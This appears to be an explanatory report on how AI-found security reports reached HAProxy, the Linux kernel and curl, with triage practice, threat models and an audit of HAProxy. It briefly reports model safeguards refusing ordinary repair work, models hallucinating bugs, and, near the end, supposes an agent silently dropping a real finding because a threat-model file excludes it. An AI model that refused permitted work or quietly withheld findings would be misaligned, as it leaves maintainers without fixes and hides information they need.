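# HAProxy's lead developer on AI-found bug reports and access to AI models

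## HAProxy, Willy Tarreau and how security reports are handled

On 19 November 2026 Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of the load balancer HAProxy, published an essay titled *On the use of AI-based tools to find bugs in open source software* on the blog of HAProxy Technologies, the company where he works, which sells security products. Tarreau (November 2026) wrote that AI models now find real and deep bugs in open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change. He complained that most reports reach a project's maintainers, the people who review, fix and release its code, without a test that triggers the bug or a patch that repairs it. The AI company Anthropic let other people run Mythos, its most powerful model, on his code, while his own requests for access were unsuccessful. The models he could use had safeguards, which make a model refuse a request or hand it to a weaker model, and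 these kept interrupting ordinary repair work. He wants AI companies to sell developers a cheap subscription without those limits for work on public projects, and he has begun trying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said at the start of the essay that it describes his personal experience and not the views of everyone at the company or in the community.

### HAProxy and its lead developer

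A busy website runs on many servers, and a load balancer accepts each visitor's connection and passes the request to one of them. HAProxy has done this job since December 2001, and its users have included GitHub and Stack Overflow. On its website, its developers call it the de facto standard open-source load balancer and note that most mainstream Linux distributions ship it. They do not know how many people run it, because the program does not identify itself and they learn of a user only when an administrator tells them.

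Flaws in HAProxy matter because the load balancer has to accept connections from strangers, even when an administrator has closed network ports and hardened the operating system. Its developers say it "runs at the edge and takes all the dirty traffic". It is also a large program written in C, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, so one unchecked length can crash the whole process. Version 3.3.2 contains about 275,000 lines of C.

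The developers have filled that code with checks for conditions that should never occur, and HAProxy stops at once when one fails, because they prefer a crash to corrupted data or a break-in. But an attacker who can trigger such a failure can take every site behind the load balancer offline. On the day of Tarreau's essay, HAProxy Technologies announced three flaws of this kind. Anyone able to open a connection could crash the process by sending crafted traffic over HTTP/2 or HTTP/3, the two newer versions of the web's protocol, and could do it again after every restart. In one case the check itself was wrong, because it treated a valid shift of buffered data as impossible. None of the three flaws exposed data or let an attacker run code.

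HAProxy's code is good by the usual measures. The security firm Almond audited version 3.2.5 and, according to HAProxy Technologies' *Zero crashes, zero compromises*, found no vulnerabilities in HAProxy's own source and one in an outside library, which already had a patch. But two flaws that an outside researcher reported in early 2026 affect a range of versions that includes 3.2.5. The audit missed these bugs, which is some reason to take seriously the idea that a new kind of tool might find more.

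Tarreau wrote the first version of HAProxy, accepted its first outside contribution in 2004 and became a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in 2006, according to HAProxy Technologies' *Authors* page. He also sits on the kernel's security team, a small group that receives private reports of flaws in the kernel. Those reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day by spring 2026, according to figures from Tarreau quoted in Willison (2026). In May 2026 he posted rules for people who report bugs with AI help to the Linux kernel mailing list. He therefore receives these reports on both HAProxy and the kernel, which is a far larger project. He is also a party to the dispute, since he would like his own workload to shrink.

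That workload was lopsided before AI reports became common. HAProxy's *CONTRIBUTING* file, which sets out the project's rules for people who send in code, describes a very small core team, mostly paid for the work, and a circle of participants who mostly give their spare time. Ideally, according to the file, developers would spend the most time on new features, then on fixing bugs, then on carrying fixes into older versions, and the least on reviewing other people's code. In practice the order is exactly reversed, with review taking the most time and new features the least.

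### The life of a security report

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do something they must not be able to do under the project's threat model. A threat model is a project's written statement of whom it defends against, what it protects and what it trusts. In a security report, someone tells a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could use. The project then has to work out whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

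The two flaws from early 2026 are a good example because much of how they were handled is public. Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada found both in HAProxy's handling of QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3. A QUIC client's first packet can carry a token that the server issued to it earlier. HAProxy did not check the token's length properly, so a malformed packet could make the result of a calculation fall below zero. In C, a number that cannot be negative wraps round to a very large value instead, and this crashed the process. In the other flaw, a number cut short in the middle of a packet sent HAProxy's parser into an endless loop until a watchdog killed the process.

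Reporters normally tell a project about a security flaw in private, so that attackers do not learn of it before users have a fix. *Reporting vulnerabilities*, the rules for the data-transfer tool curl, forbids even an entry in the project's public bug tracker before the formal announcement. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires a report to include the exact version or commit (a recorded change to the code, with its own identifier), a description of the problem, a reproducer, and any special conditions the bug needs. Kernel developers would also like the suspected file, a tested fix and a way for users to protect themselves in the meantime. Manizada sent a detailed analysis and a working reproducer, and the HAProxy team thanked him publicly.

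Kernel developers now make an exception to the secrecy for bugs found with AI help. They tell reporters to treat any such bug as already public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. Only the reproducer stays private. The Linux kernel documentation page had no such rule in June 2026.

Somebody then has to triage the report, deciding whether the bug is real, how serious it is and whether it has already been fixed. Some reports are false positives, where the bug does not exist or nobody can reach it. Others describe real bugs that give an attacker nothing. Kernel developers say that most reports to their security list are of this second kind, sent by people who did not know the threat model. HAProxy's maintainers begin with questions such as whether the behaviour is normal, when it started and whether somebody intended it. Only a person who knows the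 code well can answer them.

Triage takes much of the human time. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), said that assessing each issue takes hours to days, while the fix is "usually quick" once somebody has confirmed the problem. He also found that better reports take longer to assess. A report about a function that does not exist can be dismissed as soon as somebody looks for the function, but a technically correct one requires the reader to decide whether the fault has any consequence for security. In a pilot described by Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft sorted thousands of raw AI findings to produce 99 checked private reports for six projects.

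A reproducer is a test that triggers the reported bug in unmodified code. Kernel developers hold that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable, and so is not a security bug. This rule is strict and can exclude real flaws that depend on timing that is difficult to recreate, but it puts the work on the person making the claim. Without a reproducer, a maintainer has to build the right version, guess the configuration and craft the hostile traffic before knowing whether there is anything to fix. Maintainers can later use the same test to check whether the fix worked and whether an older version has the bug.

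HAProxy's developers often use a tool called git bisect to find the change that introduced a fault. It picks a version halfway through the project's history, the developer tests that version for the fault, and the tool rules out the half that cannot contain the change. Repeating this to search a thousand changes takes about ten tests. The developer then has to fix the fault without undoing what the original change was meant to do.

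The patch for the token flaw, which Debian reproduces in its HAProxy package records, is dated 9 February 2026 and adds five lines to one file. HAProxy should only parse tokens that it issued, which have a known length, so the new code rejects tokens of any other length. Although the patch is short, knowing that it is safe requires understanding what the tokens are for.

HAProxy runs its regression tests on a wide variety of platforms, but automatic tests catch only some of what can go wrong with a patch, so a reviewer still has to read the change and its commit message. The maintainers insist that the message explain what problem the patch solves, why it is a problem and how the patch addresses it, because the next person to handle the patch will probably not be an expert in that part of the code.

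Backporting a fix means carrying it into older versions that the project still maintains. HAProxy has many of these, because the team releases two major versions a year and supports even-numbered ones for five years and odd-numbered ones for 12 to 18 months. Developers fix the development version first, then work back through the older branches one at a time, newest first, so that upgrading never brings back a bug that was already fixed in the user's previous version. Because the code differs between branches, someone must decide whether each branch needs the fix, which earlier patches the fix depends on, and how to adapt it if it no longer fits.

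The token patch carried a note that it "must be backported up to 3.0", and it went into four branches. The two HTTP/2 flaws of November 2026 affected versions as old as 2.6. HAProxy Technologies had to fix six branches of the free edition, along with the commercial editions, appliances and products for Kubernetes (a system for running applications across many machines) built on them. Its bulletin for the two flaws lists 25 fixed releases.

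**Release and CVE.** HAProxy Technologies' *security update* (2026) announced fixed versions for Manizada's two flaws on 12 February, three days after the date on the token patch. Ubuntu published its security notice, *USN-8036-1* (2026), the same day. Other projects allow a little more time. Linux kernel developers try to publish a fix as soon as it is ready, but will hold it for up to seven days, or exceptionally fourteen, when large users need to coordinate their updates.

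The last step in handling a security report is usually the CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, generally with a severity score out of ten. Two competent organisations can disagree widely about how bad the same bug is. HAProxy Technologies scored both February flaws at 7.5, which counts as high, while Spain's cybersecurity institute gives the endless-loop flaw 3.7, which counts as low, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26080* (2026). That entry has a publication date of 20 July, more than five months after the fix, and the November fixes went out before their CVE numbers existed. A researcher can put a CVE on a résumé, but the maintainers' work is mostly over by the time it appears. The kernel's security team does not assign CVEs and sends anyone who wants one to a separate team.

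### How an AI agent looks for bugs

Older bug-finding tools are fairly mechanical. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program vast numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. An AI coding agent works more like a human reviewer. It combines a large language model, which is a system trained on huge amounts of text and code, with software that lets the model open files, search them and run commands, then returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Given HAProxy's source, an agent might start at the function that receives packets from the network and follow the calls from there, noting what each function assumes about the data and whether the code checks those assumptions. With the token flaw, that route would lead to an unchecked length. The agent could then compile HAProxy and write a small program that sends a token of the wrong length to see whether the process crashes.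 If it does, the agent can write a patch, rebuild and run the same test again; otherwise, it revises its guess or drops it.

Tarreau was struck by how much code such a model can consider at once, enough to cover the whole area under scrutiny. He also noticed that most of a session is spent "building and running local reproducers", with little spent reading or writing code. Those are the slow steps, and an agent asked only for a list of suspicious places can skip them. The result is then an untested guess in confident prose, which somebody on the project has to test. Kernel developers now tell anyone who uses an AI assistant to work on the current source and note the commit, verify that the bug is real, write a fix, build it without warnings, and identify the right maintainers before sending anything.

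## 2024 to spring 2026: AI reports go from mostly false to mostly correct

### The kernel security list

Tarreau gave his figures for the kernel's security list in March 2026, in a comment on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. According to the passage that Willison reprinted, the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That number then rose to about ten a week, and the whole increase was AI slop, the usual name for worthless machine-written text. At the beginning of 2026, it jumped to between five and ten a day. Most of these later reports were correct, and the security team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

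Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, or about 12 to 35 times the old rate of two to three a week. If reports came only on weekdays, the new rate would be about 8 to 25 times the old one. Tarreau hedged his figures with "maybe" and "probably", but the increase is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases and has worked on the security team since 2005, gave a lower figure for worthless reports. He wrote that the team was averaging about one "AI-hallucinated" report a week, a remark that LWN reprinted as its *Quote of the week* (2025). Tarreau's numbers imply seven or eight worthless reports a week over roughly the same period. The two may have had different months in mind, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only bugs that a model had made up entirely. He also mentioned one real bug recently found with an AI tool, which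 the finders had checked before reporting it with a patch.

A correct report describes a real bug, but not necessarily a vulnerability. In a discussion started by hanno (2026), a developer of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, said that the quality of AI-assisted reports had "skyrocketed" late in 2025. But he said the AI models could not follow a complicated security model, so they often reported real bugs that had no effect on security. Tarreau later wrote threat models partly for this reason. AI models also still get plain facts wrong. In his 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman put the error rate of even the best ones at a quarter.

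Tarreau wrote that every day the list now received the same bug from two different people, which had never happened before. People who look for bugs by hand pick a part of the kernel and follow a hunch, perhaps for weeks, so two of them are unlikely to find the same bug in the same week. But people who give similar instructions to the same few models, and point them at the same code, tend to get the same answers. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware reported that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes already weeks old. Duplicates take up maintainers' time even when they are correct, although the overlap may also give some idea of how many bugs are left.

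Later figures for the kernel count CVEs instead of incoming reports. Kroah-Hartman published a graph that shows about 500 for version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026). TechSpot (2026) described the same graph as staying near 500 from 6.9 to 6.19, so nearly all of the growth came in three releases. Developers accepted and fixed these flaws, so slop cannot account for the growth. Kroah-Hartman told a conference of network developers that the networking code was taking the brunt of the reports by July.

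### Slop and real bugs at curl

For much of 2025, the data-transfer tool curl received both AI slop and reports of real flaws found with AI. Daniel Stenberg had been complaining on his blog about AI-written reports for some time. In a February 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, he said the share of security reports that described a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

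Stenberg's favourite example came in May 2025. Somebody claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3 and attached a demonstration, a description of the test setup and output from a debugger. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake, but the report looked legitimate. Stenberg said he was inexperienced with such reports then and wasted far too much time on it.

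He suspected that people were doing it for money. curl paid a bounty of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which he thought was why every report arrived with the label "critical". He tried several remedies before touching the bounty:

- A submission form asked reporters to declare any help from AI. Only the first three or four answered honestly.
- He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
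- He shamed them in public, which helped somewhat.

The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026, the day of his talk. Three days later he posted that early data suggested the closure might not make much difference.

By then curl had also merged many fixes for bugs that AI tools had found. Stenberg recounted in *ignore the slop* and earlier blog posts that the project received its first accurate AI-assisted security report on 11 August 2025, from Google's Big Sleep team. In mid-September Joshua Rogers, a researcher the curl developers had never dealt with, reported a flaw in code that combined the old FTP protocol with Kerberos, a login system. The flaw was real, but the surrounding code was so broken for other reasons that nobody could have reached it. The developers removed the feature.

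Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing worked through it in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. The rest included some false positives and many points that the developers considered too minor to fix or did not quite agree with. Rogers later sent lists of 47 and 158 more, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent about 20, bringing the total to over 400.

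The size of the list surprised Stenberg because curl's developers already ran half a dozen conventional analysers and fixed everything those tools flagged. Conventional analysers miss faults partly because they usually have to build the program first, and curl can be built with too many combinations of operating system and library to check them all. ZeroPath reads the source without building it, so it covers code that other tools rarely touch. It also compares code with the comments beside it. In one case, a comment said callers could leave out an argument, but the code always wrote to that argument and would have crashed without it. The developers fixed the comment. Stenberg noted that an outdated comment can cause the tool to report a fault that does not exist.

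Most of the finds were small, such as mixed-up variables, minor memory leaks and confused return codes. But the work continued with other tools, and by May 2026 Stenberg counted 200 to 300 fixes from AI analysis over eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities.

The outside reports improved in March 2026. curl had moved its security reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, found GitHub inadequate and moved back. From then on, Stenberg wrote, slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16 per cent, and many more of the others described at least an ordinary bug. The team received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 volume. At the same confirmation rate, that would mean four to five times as many real vulnerabilities. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already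 had a record twelve vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

So "mostly correct" at curl still means that about five reports in six are not vulnerabilities. Stenberg has published no figure for the share that describe a real bug of any kind, and his statement that reports are "typically accurate and correct" rests on his own reading of them. He has read hundreds, though, and was among the loudest critics of the earlier ones, so he has little reason to overstate their quality. He does complain that reports run to hundreds of lines, with convoluted explanations and repetition, and he would like the person who sends one to write a short first paragraph explaining the problem. No curl vulnerability has rated above medium severity since a high-severity one in October 2023.

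Stenberg finds that AI-assisted reports often include a good reproducer, which used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two", but the hundreds of reports that Tarreau saw in the months before his November essay almost always lacked one. The software may explain some of the difference. Anyone can run curl on a laptop, while reproducing a kernel bug may need particular hardware, and a load balancer needs clients, servers and a configuration before it does anything.

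### A missing check in HAProxy

In April 2026, a researcher who writes as r3verii published a flaw in HAProxy's HTTP/3 code and described the search. r3verii did not know C deeply and could not have kept HAProxy's design in mind, but had spent the year studying what goes wrong when a proxy translates between versions of HTTP. HAProxy does this when it accepts an HTTP/3 request from a visitor and passes it to a server in the older HTTP/1.1.

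The relevant code was about 8,000 lines long. r3verii asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6, precise questions about it, such as whether a certain check always ran. The agent traced each path through the functions and explained what every piece did.

A request can state in advance how much data will follow. HAProxy has a function that compares the stated amount with what arrives and rejects the request if they differ, but in one unusual case the program skipped this comparison. HAProxy could then forward an incomplete request to the server behind it and mark it as complete. Because visitors can share a connection to that server, the server could mix up one visitor's request with another's.

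r3verii tested the finding in a local lab before reporting it privately, and the HAProxy team confirmed it and released fixes for five branches. This is AI-assisted research done about as well as a maintainer could hope. The model supplied the knowledge of C. The human knew where proxies tend to fail, asked the right question and checked the answer by experiment. Somebody who had simply asked for a list of bugs might have received the same finding buried among fifty others, with no way of telling which was real.

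### Projects narrow what they accept

Kernel developers spent much of 2026 reducing the mail reaching their private security list. On 26 April, Tarreau proposed a change to the kernel's rules, *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), asking reporters to stop copying the security team on every message, because automated reports had left the team with far more mail than it needed. A week later, he proposed wording to separate security bugs from the ordinary ones that automated tools were finding in "random locations of the kernel".

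In November Torvalds merged a larger revision, again from Tarreau. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the private list is now only for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, give attackers abilities they should not have on a correctly configured production system, and threaten many users. A bug in a file that has a single maintainer and has not changed for over a year, such as a driver for very old hardware, needs no private report. Developers will not process a report that gives the affected version only as "latest mainline".

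Newcomers must also send one report by itself and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more, and those who ignore this may get no reply. Rudra (2026) explained in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the maintainers want answers to their questions within seven days and will most likely drop a report that goes unanswered for longer. This is a reasonable test of whether a person understands the report. Someone who passed on a model's output without reading it can still paste the maintainers' questions back into the model, but that takes more work than sending twenty reports and ignoring the replies.

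Tarreau also removed the list's address from two other kernel documents. He suspected people were finding it there, which would explain why so many had evidently never read the rules.

Stenberg said at FOSDEM that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to send good ones. The kernel's rules have this problem too, since a serious flaw could be dropped because its finder was ill for a week. The security team has tried to reduce this risk by telling people who are unsure to report privately anyway, because it "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability".

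Some maintainers have instead deleted the code that attracts the reports. curl's maintainers removed its Kerberos support for FTP, and Kroah-Hartman removed an old kernel driver, vme_user, in response to a run of AI-found bugs. Deletion takes little work and is permanent, but it only works for features that hardly anyone uses.

### Why the reports improved

Projects in quite different circumstances from curl's saw the same improvement, so the end of curl's bounty, which removed the reward for sending junk, probably doesn't fully explain the change there. When Stenberg asked on social media in April 2026, people from more than two dozen other projects, including HAProxy, Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing it too, though he called the poll unscientific. At FOSDEM, a developer whose project had never paid a bounty reported a 600 per cent increase in poor reports, so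 money was not the only thing that had attracted them.

The timing suggests that better models caused the improvement. The systemd developer noticed it in late 2025, Tarreau at the beginning of 2026 and Stenberg in March. Kroah-Hartman was still counting hallucinated reports in 2025, but on 26 March 2026 he told hanno, who had been reluctant to believe that AI was now good at finding bugs, "It is real". According to LWN's *A flood of useful security reports*, Google's security researchers found in 2024 that models could identify real flaws, but only in small benchmark problems and with a lot of structure and guidance. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found real vulnerabilities in important open-source software, including the kernel, with much less help. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (2026), by the database company Materialize, dates the company's own success with bug-finding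 agents to the same month and model.

However, Rogers and Fort sent curl their lists in September 2025, months before that model came out. They had tools built for the purpose, and Rogers, at least, clearly knew what he was doing. Stenberg concluded at FOSDEM that the problem was people more than AI, because a clever person with a good tool could do very good work while others sent in whatever a chatbot told them. The users' skill therefore explains the good reports of 2025 fairly well.

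They do not explain 2026, when the skill needed seems to have fallen. By May, Stenberg thought that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could find security problems. Tarreau wrote that reporters often have no idea what problem the model has reported, yet he had judged most of that spring's kernel reports correct. Kroah-Hartman described an unnamed person who ran a model over 200 targets for three days and got 108 verified critical findings for $10,000, or about $93 each. The story is second-hand and does not say how anyone verified the findings, but the instruction in his example is only a few lines long.

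Being able to run code probably matters less for finding bugs than for ruling out false ones. ZeroPath found dozens of real faults in curl without building it, and r3verii's agent found the missing check by reading the code. An agent that can compile the program and test its guess should produce fewer false positives, which would fit the good reproducers that curl now receives. But if Tarreau is right that most reports reach him without a reproducer, many of the correct ones show no sign that anyone ran any code. Some agents may have run tests that the reporters didn't pass on.

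Better models are the most likely main cause of the improvement, though the evidence is mostly timing and the impressions of a few maintainers. A test would give the same people an old model and a new one and compare the reports they submit. Existing reports are not much help because, according to Stenberg, the people who send them rarely mention which model they used.

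## Threat models written to tell AI tools what counts as a vulnerability

The better reports of 2026 still included many real bugs that gave an attacker no advantage. An AI model can see from source code that a program never checks a length, but the code rarely shows whether that length comes from a stranger on the internet or from the machine's own administrator. Tarreau (November 2026) wrote that he had documented the threat models of the Linux kernel and HAProxy to help language models judge severity better and to stop people from reporting problems that could not happen or did no harm.

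### The kernel's threat model

Kernel developers shared many assumptions about what the kernel protects against, and reporters kept guessing them wrong. On 9 May 2026, in the third version of his patch series *Documentation*, Tarreau set out the assumptions in a new 236-line file, threat-model.rst. He explained that a separate file would let developers add rules for particular parts of the kernel without changing the reporting guide.

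Another patch in the series included a complaint that AI-generated reports misunderstood the kernel's threat model, but didn't include a pointer to the new file. One reviewer replied, "If only we had a shiny new document describing that threat model," and the developers added a link. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told Tarreau on 12 May that he had applied the series. He then sent it to Torvalds among the fixes for version 7.1. According to the file's *History log*, he wanted it out quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

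*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, assumes that the hardware behaves as specified and that the administrator may do anything. It mainly covers attacks by ordinary users of the same machine. A user without special privileges must not be able to read another user's private files or memory, change the kernel's settings, or crash or hang the system. An administrator can also grant individual privileges, called capabilities. A user with CAP_NET_ADMIN, for example, is allowed to reconfigure the network, so doing that is not an attack. The document hardly mentions attackers who have no account and only send packets, although crashing the machine that way would plainly break the rule against crashing the system.

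Whether a kernel crash is a vulnerability therefore depends on who can cause it. It is a vulnerability if any user can crash the machine with a short program, but an ordinary bug if only root, the administrator account, can do so by writing to a privileged device, since root could have switched the machine off anyway.

Tarreau also listed classes of fault that kernel developers handle as ordinary bugs, however alarming they look in a report:

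- Faults in kernels that nobody maintains any more, in experimental code, or in features meant only for debugging.
- Attacks that work only in a silent laboratory, or that cost far more than they could gain. One example in the file is an attacker who builds a complete keyboard emulator to read seven uninitialised bytes.
- Leaks of small scraps of memory that the attacker cannot choose.
- Crashes caused by a corrupted or malicious disk image, or by a fake USB device that breaks its own specification.
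- Attacks that need physical access to the machine, unless the administrator has turned on a protection against them.

A failed defence does not by itself count as a vulnerability either. For example, the kernel can load its code at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. Someone who works out the addresses still needs a memory bug to use them, so kernel developers call such a failure a weakness.

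They still want reports of all these faults and will fix them where they reasonably can, but they prefer to discuss ordinary bugs in public. A small closed group has less chance to test a fix and may not notice that it breaks somebody's legitimate use.

The reporting rules in the Linux kernel documentation now include instructions for the AI assistant. It must write the report in plain text and put a temporary section at the top with the addresses of the right maintainers. The human deletes this section before sending the report. Under the rules, reporters should also have their tool read the threat model, and should state a verifiable impact, such as "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", without listing theoretical consequences.

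Anyone who finds a borderline bug with AI help still faces conflicting guidance. The rule for AI-found bugs is to report it openly, but the advice for doubtful cases is to report it privately.

### How the file can change a report

A language model's answer depends on its training and on its context, the text it is processing. When an agent opens the threat model, that text is added to the context alongside the source code. The language model can then assess a bug against the attacker described there, but its training hasn't changed, so it gets no better at spotting an unchecked length. Without that description, it will probably lean towards the worst case, because published accounts of kernel memory bugs are mostly about serious ones.

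An agent might find an unchecked length in the code that reads a file system from a disk. Working from the code alone, it might label the bug critical because an attacker could supply a crafted disk image, corrupt the kernel's memory and take over the machine. Each step could be correct, but the agent would learn from the threat model that attaching a disk is a privileged operation and that kernel developers class faults from crafted images as regular bugs. It should then look for a way to reach the same code without that privilege. If it finds none, it should send an ordinary bug report with a patch to the public list.

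The threat model file has no effect unless the agent reads it. It was added to the kernel's source tree in version 7.1, so an agent working on an older kernel may never see it. Tarreau blames this for the weaker results on Linux, where some researchers still work on versions without the documentation. The kernel's rules would solve the problem by making the assistant work on current source, but only for people who follow them.

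### HAProxy's threat model and the ANSSI audit

Tarreau's essay does not date HAProxy's threat model or describe its contents, but the way the developers have classified flaws shows roughly what they count as a vulnerability. They treat anyone who connects over the network as hostile and trust the administrator who writes the configuration file. The three flaws of November 2026 were therefore clear vulnerabilities, because they let a stranger stop the whole process.

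Other proxy projects have published similar documents, including Envoy, which is also widely used. Envoy's developers generally trust the outside services it consults while handling a request, such as one that decides whether a visitor may log in. Envoy's *Threat model* also limits features marked as alpha to trusted deployments, and the developers don't treat faults in those features as vulnerabilities.

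Almond's audit of HAProxy 3.2.5 produced two cases that test HAProxy's definition of a vulnerability. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, paid for the audit, which took 60 person-days between 7 October and 2 December 2025. Almond's *Technical Audit Report HAProxy Version 3.2.5* (2025) describes how the auditors installed the program from its Debian package on a test network with four web servers and two client machines. They read the source, fuzzed the program and tried to bypass its access rules.

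They began with CodeSonar, a conventional code analyser, which raised 1,866 alerts. They examined 567 of these and found one that could lead to a bug. Rogers's AI-made list for curl did far better, with about one entry in four leading to a fix, although the programs differ and curl's developers counted trivial fixes.

The fuzzing went as follows.

| What the auditors fuzzed | Who can normally reach it | Duration | Result |
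|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/1 handling | Anyone who can connect | More than 1 day | No crash |
| HTTP/2 handling | Anyone who can connect | More than 4 days | No crash |
| Internal control sockets | Root and HAProxy's own user account | 25 days | No crash |
| Configuration settings | The administrator | Not given | Crashes from bad values in two settings |

HAProxy Technologies announced these results under the heading "25 days of fuzzing, zero crashes". The auditors spent those 25 days on the control sockets, which a stranger cannot reach unless an administrator exposes them. They fuzzed HTTP/1, which faces the internet, for little more than one day. They fuzzed HTTP/2 for four days but missed crashes that other researchers reported in 2026. They describe no fuzzing of QUIC, where Manizada soon found two flaws. The results are good evidence that HAProxy handles malformed input well, but weak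 evidence that no such crashes remained.

The one vulnerability on Almond's list was in mjson, an outside library that HAProxy uses to read JSON, a common data format. According to HAProxy Technologies' *haproxy security update*, a request containing very large values could keep the library busy until HAProxy's watchdog killed the process. Only configurations that used certain JSON functions were at risk, but an attacker only had to be able to send them a request.

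### A crash at startup

The configuration crashes occurred when the auditors tried random values for settings they had collected from HAProxy's documentation. Absurdly large or negative numbers in two settings, tune.http.maxhdr and tune.stick-counters, caused a memory error. Almond classed this as a "technical fact", its term for a minor flaw or bad practice that doesn't lead to an attack.

That seems right under a threat model that trusts the administrator. Anyone who can edit the configuration can already stop HAProxy or send its traffic somewhere else, so the crash gives them no new power. The auditors' worry was still reasonable, because administrators often copy configuration from websites, and the auditors could not rule out that a bad value in some other setting would let an attacker run code. Most administrators would notice a pasted line that sent their traffic to an unknown server,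 but a strange number in a tuning setting is easier to miss.

HAProxy Technologies wrote that its developers fixed the startup problem immediately and released the fix in the week after the preliminary report. It gave tune.maxpollevents, where CodeSonar had found the possible bug, as its example of a faulty setting. It did not mention the two settings that caused crashes during the fuzzing.

Whether a mistake counts as a vulnerability also depends on who writes the configuration. In Kubernetes, several application teams may share one HAProxy controller. Until version 3.4, released in November 2026, the controller accepted raw snippets of HAProxy configuration. If a team could use a snippet to crash a load balancer that others relied on, the same mistake would be a vulnerability. Developers replaced the snippets with structured settings, which HAProxy Technologies presents as a more controlled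 way to change HAProxy's behaviour.

### A path rule that an encoded URL slips past

The other case is harder to classify. The auditors wrote a rule that blocked one client machine from opening the page /login, then requested /log%69n from that machine and got the page. In a web address, %69 is another way to write the letter i. HAProxy compared the text of the address with the rule, found no match and let the request through. The web server behind it decoded %69 and served the login page.

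Almond's auditors first called this a vulnerability. HAProxy's developers replied that they had long known about the behaviour and kept it for compatibility. A proxy can't determine how every server behind it reads an address. Windows servers, for instance, treat capital and small letters as the same, unlike Unix servers, and some systems treat a backslash as a folder separator. HAProxy Technologies argued that a server might legitimately treat /login and /log%69n as separate pages, so decoding every address by default could break a working site.

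The developers advise blocking everything and then allowing the addresses that the site needs, so that an unexpected spelling of an address stays blocked. Administrators can also turn on decoding with the normalize-uri directive, or buy the company's web application firewall, which decodes automatically. The first two remedies are free, but the company earns money from the third.

HAProxy's developers do accept a similar flaw from 2024 as a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2024-53008* (2024) records that HAProxy interpreted some HTTP requests inconsistently, which could let a remote attacker reach a path that an access rule should have blocked. The result for the site's owner is the same as with /log%69n, since a stranger opens a forbidden page. But in the 2024 case HAProxy misread the request, whereas with the encoded address it applied the rule exactly as written, and the administrator had written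 the wrong rule.

The distinction is defensible, but the bypass can do harm even if it is a configuration matter. Professional auditors wrote the unsafe rule without noticing, so busy administrators surely do too. HAProxy Technologies acknowledged this when it said that the auditors' mistake had made the team think about warnings. HAProxy 3.5, announced on 2 December 2026, prints a notice at startup about access rules that may interpret a URL differently from the application. Matching itself has not changed, but administrators now have a chance to learn about the problem before an attacker does.

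### Whether the number of pointless reports fell

Tarreau wrote that the threat models had "noticeably reduced the rate of boring reports on both projects", though not yet enough on Linux. He gave no figures, and the published kernel counts can't be used to check his claim. They cover reports that arrived before May 2026 and CVEs that developers assigned later, but a threat model should reduce the reports that never become CVEs.

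Tarreau sees the reports on both projects, so his impression is some evidence, but he also wrote the threat models. On the kernel, he made other changes over the same months, such as telling reporters to stop copying the security team on every message, which alone would reduce the team's mail. HAProxy might show the effect of the threat model more clearly if its reporting rules stayed the same, but he gives no count there either. To separate the causes, someone could fairly easily run one agent twice on the same source code, with and without the threat model, and ask maintainers to judge both sets of reports.

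### Could a project define real risks away?

Tarreau helps decide which reports he must handle urgently, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether he has excluded some real dangers. Malicious disk images are a good example. The kernel's developers hold the administrator responsible for whatever disks the machine attaches, but many desktop systems attach a USB stick as soon as somebody plugs it in. Linux distributions have their own threat models and choose their own settings, so responsibility for this danger falls to them, though the laptop's owner may not know that.

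Loose wording can also exclude too much. The kernel's list ends by ruling out any issue that an administrator could mitigate with proper permissions and limits. This rule makes sense where it appears, under a heading about functional and performance regressions. But an AI model that applied it to everything could dismiss many attacks because some permission or limit would have prevented them.

A mistake like this matters more when the reader is an AI agent. Human researchers who think a project is wrong about what counts as a vulnerability will often argue, as Almond's auditors did at first about the encoded address. An agent that follows the file may drop the finding without telling anyone, and so may every other agent that reads it. If the auditors had known HAProxy's position and left the bypass out of their report, version 3.5 might not have the startup notice.

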